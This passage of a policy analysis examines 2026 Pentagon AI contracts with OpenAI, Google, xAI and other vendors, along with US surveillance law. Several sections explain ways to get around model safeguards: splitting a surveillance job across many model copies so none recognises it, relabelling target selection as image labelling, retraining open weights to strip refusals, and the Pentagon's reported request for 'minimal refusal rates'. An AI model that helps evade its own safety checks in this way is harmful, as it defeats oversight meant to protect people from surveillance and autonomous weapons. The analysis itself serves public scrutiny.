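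### Surveillance before and after the revision

The February text requires any handling of private information for intelligence purposes to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 on intelligence, and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The system may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also may not be used for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits the use of soldiers as police) and other laws.

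The Pentagon had to obey all of these laws anyway. Understanding AI points out that they were in force before 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The word "unconstrained" adds little, since the government can say that any program with a rule is constrained.

The February text did not mention commercially available information, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had apparently broken down. Mulligan told a questioner not to worry about the Pentagon analyzing such data at scale because it "has no legal authority to do this". But the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought Americans' phone location data and written in a memo that it did not think it needed a warrant.

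The March revision directly addressed domestic surveillance. Its first sentence opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to surveil US persons and nationals at home. In another sentence, "the Department understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

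Carson thought the new language was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because current law lets agencies analyze commercial databases about Americans and the contract now appeared not to. In a passage thezvi quotes at length, he then imagined himself as an "evil" Pentagon general counsel trying to get around it. FISA, which the clause cites, has a technical definition of surveillance that centers on intercepting communications, so the counsel would say that searching purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" have no such definition, but they suggest continuing activity, so a single query about who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York might be neither. The counsel would also point to the phrase "the Department understands", since the parties could have written simply that the clause prohibits these things.

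The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also pose a problem because agencies that sweep up Americans' data under Executive Order 12333 generally describe it as incidental to some foreign purpose, as Laperruque (2026) explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*. His example is US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to surveil any. The government has also long held that collecting data counts as surveillance but searching it afterwards does not. The March text's reference to the "use" of purchased data seems to reject that distinction, but Laperruque thinks the government could still argue that analyzing data it already holds is not tracking or monitoring.

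Tillipman worries that the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", might limit the prohibition to surveillance that is already illegal rather than merely reinforce it. She leans towards this reading because the whole agreement defines its guardrails by reference to laws that the Pentagon interprets. This may explain why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what sounded like the terms it had refused Anthropic, which wanted a prohibition that held whatever the law allowed. According to thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Michael had said publicly on February 28 that spying on Americans' communications, "including via commercial collection", would be unlawful. On that view, the Pentagon gave up nothing by signing the March text, and the clause would be tested only if the Pentagon's lawyers decided that some of this analysis was lawful.

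### The NSA and other intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon, so a contract with the Pentagon could cover it. Before the revision, Mulligan had hinted that OpenAI's contract did not, but the guest post called her statements unclear and counted eight other intelligence agencies within the department that nobody had mentioned. On March 2, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services, and that serving them would require a new agreement. Altman wrote that this would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

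Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction, given how much data the intelligence agencies buy and the NSA's record of dragnet surveillance. But OpenAI described the exclusion without quoting a clause. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff on a joint task force could use the models, and whether an intelligence agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a query for it. The exclusion would apparently also not cover Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app data he cites, because it is a combat command and not an intelligence agency.

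The revision appeared to resolve the guest post's complaint that the contract did not address purchased data, and it included a public answer about the NSA. It did not resolve the other objections. OpenAI did not add a date to "applicable law" or change the weapons clause. It also did not publish anything about who decides whether a use is lawful, or what the company can do if it disagrees with the Pentagon's view.

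Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thought the critics were paying too much attention to legalese. He argued in *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* (2026) that a contract matters for the "shared understanding" between the parties about what the models will and will not do. One reader replied with a story about a landlord and tenant who shared an understanding that the landlord would fix the dishwasher if it broke. When it broke and he didn't fix it, the tenant was glad to have a lease. Barak answered that a dispute over mass surveillance was very unlikely to reach court, and that if one did, the lawsuit would at least expose the surveillance. He put more faith in OpenAI's technical limits.

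### Cloud deployment, the safety stack and OpenAI's engineers

OpenAI argued that other labs had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. Thezvi disputed that this was true of Anthropic, writing that Claude Gov had trained refusals, monitoring classifiers and support from Anthropic engineers. The court later found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, which supports OpenAI on monitoring.

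OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI says this excludes fully autonomous weapons, which would require edge deployment. The guest post replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Barak did not think that powering a killer drone with a large cloud model "was ever a real possibility", and Understanding AI agrees that current frontier models are poorly suited to the job, which requires a small, fast model with good spatial reasoning.

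That is a good reason to doubt that the Pentagon will soon fly drones with ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's claim, because a weapon can be autonomous without one model doing everything. Software on the drone could fly it while a model in the cloud picks the targets. That would satisfy the cloud-only rule even though no human chose what to attack.

The safety stack does more to enforce OpenAI's red lines. It includes the model's trained refusals and classifiers, programs that check requests or outputs for prohibited uses. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, will not supply models without safety training, and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. According to thezvi's timeline, Altman told employees on February 27 that the government would let OpenAI build its own stack and would not force the model to do a task it refused.

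According to the guest post, this is the only one of OpenAI's safeguards that could plausibly work, and only if OpenAI may block some *lawful* uses, as Barak had suggested it may. The post calls it strange that OpenAI had not made this the center of its defense or published the clause that secures it. A filter that blocks only illegal requests would add a useful check on the Pentagon's compliance, but it would not enforce a red line stricter than the law.

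Tillipman asks which provision controls if the stack blocks something the grant permits. Hegseth's January memorandum suggests that the Pentagon would side with the grant. Thezvi describes a legal theory that a vendor that has agreed to "all lawful use" may not deliberately design its safeguards to refuse lawful requests, unless another term of the contract prohibits what the user is asking for. Thezvi does not vouch for the theory, but if it is right, the March revision was more valuable than its loopholes suggest, because it gives OpenAI a contractual reason to block domestic surveillance as OpenAI understands the term. The Pentagon would then have to contest a refusal that had already happened. The weapons clause gives OpenAI no similar basis for blocking an autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy allows.

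Altman acknowledged the arrangement's limits in early March, when he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

Barak argued that the stack need not be perfect at recognizing mass surveillance, because a surveillance program would have to get around the safeguards repeatedly and on a large scale without being noticed. But this assumes that individual requests look suspicious. One of Barak's readers thought the greater danger was that surveillance would look like ordinary data analysis, harmful only in aggregate. Understanding AI similarly argues that the Pentagon would naturally divide such a job among many copies of a model, each of which might have too little context to identify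 the work as surveillance. Barak accepted that detecting surveillance differs from detecting help with biological weapons or hacking, but thought the same process of testing and mitigation would apply. He was also glad that OpenAI was not dealing with the intelligence agencies for now, because their legitimate work might be harder to tell apart from abuse.

As its last safeguard, OpenAI would have engineers with security clearances work alongside the military and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The guest post's expert was very skeptical that the Pentagon would give them a meaningful role in sensitive settings. An engineer who discovered an abusive program would have to report on classified work, risking their career and perhaps prosecution.

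### The contract papers released in September

Some of the missing text emerged months later through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted papers on the four vendors' agreements, including an amended OpenAI contract dated February 27. Under that contract, OpenAI engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and can go to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. The released text describes this support role but no power to object. Any such power might be in a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

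The papers also bear on a question Tillipman raised in March, when OpenAI had not said what type of contract it had signed. The February 27 document appears among the amendments to the 2025 prototype deals, which were other transaction agreements. If the classified deployment falls under that agreement, OpenAI has only the dispute and termination rights it negotiated, which it has not published.

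*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents contains a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of the same numbered document. OpenAI says the released version was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the Pentagon removed it. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the executed contract. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed time to investigate.

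The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. Still, a mix-up over versions is plausible, and the papers do not show which version the parties signed. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause. This supports Tillipman's reading of the January memorandum, which is that the Pentagon objects to technical limits as well as contractual ones.

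OpenAI told The Intercept that its red lines are "also reflected in our signed agreement". The public still cannot check this. Besides the oversight section, OpenAI has not published the clause that gives it control of the safety stack, the wording of the intelligence-agency exclusion, or any definition of surveillance.

### If the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09

Suppose that in 2027 the Pentagon issues a new version of Directive 3000.09. It drops the testing requirement and any need for human control over drones that hunt enemy vehicles. A commander then connects OpenAI's cloud model to a group of drones without testing the combination and has the model choose which vehicles to destroy. The Pentagon's lawyers have concluded that the operation complies with the law of war.

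The grant allows the commander to go ahead because the use is lawful on the day it takes place. The weapons clause doesn't prevent it, since that clause requires human control only where law or policy does, and they no longer do. The Pentagon has therefore changed what the contract permits without asking OpenAI to sign anything.

OpenAI would argue that the dated reference committed the Pentagon to testing such systems as the 2023 directive required. The Pentagon would answer that the sentence only described its policy at the time. If OpenAI won, the commander would have to test the drones before using them, but could then let the model choose targets with no human involved, because the date applies to the testing rule, not to the sentence about human control.

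The safety stack could stop the operation regardless of what the directive said. If OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to select targets, or used a classifier to detect and block target selection, the drones would get no instructions. The commander would complain that OpenAI was blocking a lawful use, and the outcome might depend on the redacted oversight section. The commander might also avoid the refusal by asking the model only to label vehicles in photographs and using other software to match the labels to weapons.

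OpenAI could also try to end the contract. Its FAQ says it could do so if the government violated the terms, but on the most natural reading of the grant, the government hasn't. One reader doubted that OpenAI would walk away if it had a 50 percent chance of losing in court, since it could owe heavy damages for wrongful termination. The Pentagon might also refuse to let it leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

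## Google, xAI and the other vendors that accepted

xAI accepted the standard before OpenAI did, apparently without asking for exceptions. While the Pentagon was still threatening Anthropic, a senior administration official said that one of the three other labs was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". A second source identified the lab as xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. By February 23, xAI had signed an agreement to put its Grok model on classified systems, as a Defense official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model available there.

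The public knows very little about xAI's terms. The company did not respond to Axios, and news reports of the deal mention no limits on surveillance or weapons. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth how the February wording differed from that of a later agreement with SpaceX, which by then included xAI (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). xAI does not seem to have wanted a weapons limit. Axios described it as the only frontier lab bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from OpenAI, which had a small role turning voice commands into digital instructions.

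The standard matters most on classified networks, where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield planning. On unclassified networks, xAI, OpenAI and Google had already lifted their ordinary safeguards as part of their agreements, and one of Axios' sources thought people would mostly use the models there to make slides faster.

### The terms of Google's agreement

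Google signed its classified agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended the company's existing Pentagon contract and included API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models. Neither side has published the text. The reported wording comes from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the deal, and other outlets repeated its report.

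The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It also mentions the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

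The limits read more like a statement of intent than a prohibition. Contract drafters normally write "shall not" or "may not" to forbid something, and "should not" to recommend against it. Google could argue that "the parties agree" turns the sentence into a promise. A court might give that some weight, but Google and the Pentagon would still be promising only to avoid these uses without "appropriate" human oversight, and as far as anyone has reported, the contract does not define "appropriate". Directive 3000.09 also uses the word, requiring that weapon systems let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asks in her letter how the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate.

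The sentence is even weaker on surveillance. If the phrase about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the contract does not rule out mass surveillance of Americans that a person supervises. Google's public statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, has the same ambiguity. The company said it was committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". Anthropic's limit on surveillance had no exception for human oversight.

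Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That may be slightly too strong, because nobody outside the negotiations has seen the whole contract, but from what is public, Turner seems to be right about how the wording would work in a dispute.

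Suppose an officer asks Google's Gemini to rank a list of buildings for a missile strike, and a safety filter blocks the request. The Pentagon asks Google to loosen the filter, and Google objects, citing the contract's wording on target selection. The Pentagon answers that the oversight is appropriate because an officer will approve each strike, and that Google has agreed not to veto lawful operational decisions. Google then has to help change the filter. It might delay or try to end the contract, but under the reported terms it has no argument that the Pentagon must accept. The terms also don't tie "lawful" to the law on a particular date, so a later change in the law or in Pentagon policy would presumably change what Google has permitted.

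The biggest difference from OpenAI's agreement is the filter clause, which reportedly requires Google to adjust its technical limits on request, so Google can keep them only as long as the Pentagon accepts them. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, which would let it refuse a use before any dispute over it is settled. Google's clause fits Tillipman's view that the January memorandum targets technical limits too.

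Google can still decline particular projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. But refusing works best when the military needs the company's engineers to build something. If a general-purpose model is available for any lawful purpose, the military can use it in a project that Google never joined.

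### Google's earlier pledges and the employee letter

In 2018 Google engineers protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company gave up the contract. That June it published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It deleted both pledges in February 2025, five months before its Pentagon award and 14 months before the classified deal.

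So Google did not have to break a published pledge when it signed. The pledges had never bound it as a contract would, because Google had written them itself and could withdraw them without anyone else's consent.

On the day Google signed, hundreds of its employees published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported more than 560 signatories. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number at more than 600, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The signatories came from Google DeepMind, the cloud division and other parts of the company.

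In the letter, the Google employees asked their company to reject all classified work, whereas Anthropic had wanted to keep its classified work and exclude only two uses. The employees wrote that otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They argued that Google cannot monitor its models on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so "trust us" would be the only guardrail, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. A court's later finding that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude supports their argument. If they are right, Anthropic's two limits also depended largely on trust.

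Refusing all classified work has an obvious drawback, because most of it involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, and some of it, such as finding errors in intelligence reports or defending networks, might prevent harm. The employees wanted Google to give up this work too, because the company could not separate it from the rest.

Google signed the agreement and repeated the "consensus" on surveillance and weapons. Fortune (2026) described its tone as defiant, while several employees criticized the deal in public. Turner wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Google's staff had forced the company out of Maven in 2018. Leaving then meant losing one contract, but in April 2026 management had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from every agency and defense contractor.

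### The eight agreements of May 2026

Four days later, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that would deploy their technology "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some news reports list seven because the first version of the release left out Oracle, which the Pentagon added a few hours later.

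A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)), although the announcement had made all eight deals seem finished. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, an informal label for systems holding even more sensitive information. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying.

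The Pentagon also didn't publish any terms, so "lawful operational use" could summarize eight identical clauses or eight different ones. The New York Times, in an article carried by the Miami Herald, reported the Pentagon as saying that the companies had accepted "any lawful use", while Oracle (2026) wrote only "lawful use" in its announcement. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of each agreement, whether all eight were the same, and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. In its release, the Pentagon praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which sounds like a further hint that it does not want models that refuse lawful requests.

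Emil Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the Pentagon had signed up open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies to diversify its supply. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon policy adviser, supported the move in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). She thought staff who could compare several models would learn faster that the systems differ in accuracy and speed. She added that the Pentagon would have to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

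### Chips, cloud space and downloadable weights

Several of the eight companies gave up much less than Anthropic would have, because they had less control over use to begin with. A vendor can best enforce a usage policy when customers have to send each request to its servers, because it can then look for violations, block requests or close the account. Vendors already lose much of this power on classified networks, and with some products they never had it.

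Nvidia mainly sells chips. A chip does the same arithmetic whether the model running on it is translating a manual or choosing a target, and Nvidia has no practical way of telling which. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out computing infrastructure that can run other companies' models. A cloud provider can write conditions into its contract and could in principle cut off the service, but the customer decides what to run, and on a classified network the provider may not be allowed to see what that is.

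Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to restrict. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker's help. The license may forbid certain uses, but the maker can't see them, switch the model off or force an update. The user can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Nvidia publishes open-weight models called Nemotron, and DW describes Reflection as a startup making open-source AI. Warren pointed out that Reflection had yet to release any model publicly, so outsiders could not evaluate what the Pentagon was buying.

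A company that can't enforce a limit gives up almost nothing by promising not to impose one, so these suppliers' acceptance is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's conditions were reasonable. xAI, OpenAI and Google are the better comparison because they make the most capable proprietary models on the list. The table shows what each vendor accepted in 2026 and where the wording comes from.

| Vendor | Date | Permitted use | Stated limits | Control over technical limits |
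|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now in SpaceX) | By February 23 | "All lawful use" (reported) | None reported | Unknown |
| OpenAI | February 27, revised March 2 | "All lawful purposes" (published) | Surveillance and weapons clauses, tied to law and policy (published in part) | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" (company's statement; clause unpublished) |
| Google | April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose" (reported) | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight (reported) | Google adjusts filters at the government's request (reported) |
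| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" (Pentagon release) | None published | Unpublished; little or none over chips and downloaded weights |
| Oracle | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" (Pentagon release); "lawful use" (Oracle release) | None published | Unpublished |

### How fast the Pentagon replaced Claude

If a competitor can do the same work for the Pentagon, one vendor's refusal may change only who gets paid. But in February, one official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, and Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reported that officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable.

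Within days of the ban, ten defense companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, J2's managing partner said in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. In June, the Pentagon itself was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

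On August 31, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. Officials had also promised Claude, but the dispute ended that plan (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026)). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. He said the work on Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that had used Claude to analyze intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)).

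The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 5, according to a BBC article carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The phase-out took a little over seven months.

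It is harder to tell how well the replacements work. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not affected operations, and that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones such as Nemotron (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Neither man offered test results, and both had reasons to say the change had gone well, since Sankar's company sells the ability to switch between models and Michael had led the fight with Anthropic. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, rather than its models.

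Despite those doubts, the evidence is fairly strong that Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for the work Claude had been doing. Project Maven likewise continued with other suppliers after Google left it in 2018. Claude later became part of Maven Smart System, and Google's models are now among those the Pentagon uses in Claude's place.

This evidence concerns the work as a whole, most of which Anthropic had never objected to. It doesn't show whether the Pentagon has used any vendor's model for the two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But whether Anthropic's limits have any practical effect now depends on its competitors, and the reported terms suggest that xAI and Google could do little to prevent these uses. OpenAI could do more if its control over the safety stack is as broad as it says, though the Pentagon could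 send the work to xAI or Google instead.

If all the leading labs had refused, the Pentagon would have been in a weaker position, because in February it had no good substitute ready. Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines, and Axios' sources were not sure that OpenAI or Google would accept the standard for classified work. But xAI had already agreed, which gave the Pentagon an imperfect alternative. One official admitted that the public fight with Anthropic helped the Pentagon in its talks with the other three labs. Each vendor that signed also made the Pentagon less vulnerable to the next refusal.

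In their letter, the Google employees also sought a guarantee that Google would not "become associated with such harms". A company can avoid that association by refusing the work, even if a rival does it instead. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build an autonomous weapon has a reason to refuse whether or not the weapon gets built. If the only concern is whether it gets built, the case for refusing depends on how long that would delay the weapon and whether the replacement would be safer or more dangerous.

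The delay could be longer when a vendor has something its rivals can't match. Breaking Defense noted in May that, despite the administration's ban on Anthropic, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos, a model with significant cyber warfare capabilities that was not yet publicly available.

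## Bulk analysis of Americans' data under the standard

If a vendor that accepts the standard can do little to stop a use it dislikes, the law is the main remaining limit, and it has a large gap for data about Americans. An intelligence agency generally needs a court order to tap an American's phone in the United States, but no statute stops it from buying the phone's location history, and no court has squarely decided whether the Constitution does. The gap matters most for the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, which include the NSA.

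### What agencies already hold

In March, two advocacy groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), filed a brief supporting Anthropic's court case with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). According to the brief, much of the government's data on Americans comes from brokers, companies that compile and sell personal profiles drawn from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records.

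The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had been buying Americans' phone location data for two and a half years when it wrote its 2021 memo about not needing a warrant. It kept Americans' data in a separate database, which staff could search with approval from the agency's own officials. US Special Operations Command bought Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and then see where else any one of those phones has been. The DIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and two other Pentagon agencies have also bought "netflow" records, which can reveal what someone looks at online.

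Agencies also intercept data in bulk abroad, and Americans' messages often pass through or are stored there. According to news reports from 2013 and 2014, the NSA was collecting nearly five billion phone location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day, and recording every cell phone call in the Bahamas. Those figures are too old to show what the NSA holds now. The evidence on data purchases is better because much of it comes from the agencies' own memos and letters.

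Civilian agencies already use software to draw conclusions from such material. Customs and Border Protection analyzes drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop. The FBI has bought access to a social media tool that estimates the attitudes of the people it monitors.

The intelligence agencies know how sensitive the purchased data is. A 2022 report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, observed that no government would have been allowed to "compel billions of people to carry location tracking devices". People now carry such devices voluntarily, and the government can buy the location data.

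### The Fourth Amendment, from Carpenter to Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, so the police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some records they share with a business, such as canceled checks and the phone numbers they dial. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, would leave very little on a smartphone private, because almost everything a phone does sends data to a company.

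The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of records showing which cell towers a phone has used, because the records show a person's movements in detail. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a Virginia bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google hand over data on phones within 150 meters of the bank. Google had been logging the phones' positions about every two minutes. Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Five of them joined an opinion that protects a phone's location records, whatever length of time they cover, even when a company holds them.

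Neither case settled whether the government may buy such records. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out that in both, the government had compelled a company to produce them. Government lawyers had already argued that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over data, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. The DIA called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address data purchases. The ODNI report listed further arguments, including that intelligence work is a "special need" to which *Carpenter* may not apply, and that a company can consent to the sale without asking the people the data describes.

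*Chatrie* weakens the argument about consent. The majority wrote that people do not give the government free access to the private information companies hold about them "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that it would make little sense for this protection to disappear because the government paid for the information.

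That seems right, but Laperruque and Ringrose overstate the law when they write that any cellphone location tracking now requires a warrant. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the records is a search, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether this search was reasonable. It described the warrant requirement as a general rule for law enforcement officers seeking evidence of a crime. An intelligence agency could concede that it had conducted a search but argue that its special need made a warrant unnecessary.

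Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would have treated the location records as the user's property. He compared them to a car left with a valet. A valet has no right to sell the car, so this theory looks promising for people whose data ends up with a broker. But Gorsuch relied partly on Google's terms, which called the records the user's information and let the user delete them. Someone who had agreed to terms that let an app sell their location data might have a weaker claim.

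### FISA and the rules the executive writes itself

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data held by phone and internet companies. It doesn't cover data brokers, which barely existed at the time. The Brennan Center explains that a company barred from selling data to the government can sell it to a broker, who can then sell it to the government.

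FISA governs intelligence surveillance inside the United States. An agency must get an order from a special court, for example, to wiretap an American suspected of spying for Russia. The Pentagon maintains that FISA does not cover data purchases.

Section 702 of FISA lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. A court approves the scope of the program once a year but does not approve individual targets. The ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target emails someone in Chicago, the agency gets that email too. The FBI and other agencies can later search the stored messages for a particular American's communications without a warrant.

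Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance has continued because the law lets collection run until the court's latest annual certification expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a Brennan Center calculation that puts the expiration on March 17, 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore and extend Section 702. Some lawmakers wanted to do so before the new Congress took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed a quick renewal without major reforms such as a warrant requirement. Section 702 was still lapsed in early December.

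Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance apparently did not cover information gathered under FISA. The ACLU and CDT cite reporting that the company had not objected to the Pentagon using Claude on that information, and they think this raises questions about how Anthropic defined mass surveillance.

Executive Order 12333 governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA doesn't cover, mainly abroad. President Reagan issued it in 1981, and any president can amend it without Congress. The Pentagon applies it through DoD Manual 5240.01, which it can rewrite with the attorney general's approval.

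The manual lets intelligence staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe they need it for one of the department's functions. Publicly available information includes anything the public can buy. Under a 2024 ODNI framework, agencies are to limit their collection of sensitive personal data "to the maximum extent feasible", but only as far as their mission allows. The executive branch can rewrite the rules that deal most directly with purchased data, though it can't change the Fourth Amendment or FISA by itself.

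*Chatrie* and the lapse of Section 702 both came after xAI, OpenAI and Google signed their classified agreements. When the law becomes stricter in this way, it hardly matters whether a contract refers to the law as it stood at signing or as it stands when the AI is used, because the Pentagon has to obey the new rule. Tying a contract to the law at signing would protect Americans only if the rules later became looser, for instance if a president rewrote Executive Order 12333.

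### The argument that lawful surveillance can be mass surveillance

The Astral Codex Ten guest post on OpenAI's contract argued that the law already permits most of what people would call mass surveillance. Its first example was incidental collection. According to the post, an agency may not set out to gather Americans' data in bulk, but it may keep what it picks up while looking for something else. If it taps an undersea cable to find al-Qaeda's messages and also gets data on millions of Americans, it can store that data and later search it for a particular person.

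This is roughly right for intercepted communications. The argument is stronger for purchased data than this suggests, because the Pentagon's manual allows staff to collect information about Americans on purpose if it is for sale. The requirement to search for particular people is also a real restraint on the use of intercepted messages. Using a model to read everyone's messages and rate everyone would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, so an agency that wanted to rate everyone would find purchased data much easier to use.

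The post's second claim is that officials use "collect" to mean searching a database rather than filling it. It mentions a director of national intelligence who denied that the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. The claim no longer accurately describes the Pentagon's rules. An older regulation treated electronic data as collected only once someone had processed it into intelligible form, but since 2016 the manual has counted information as collected when an intelligence agency receives it.

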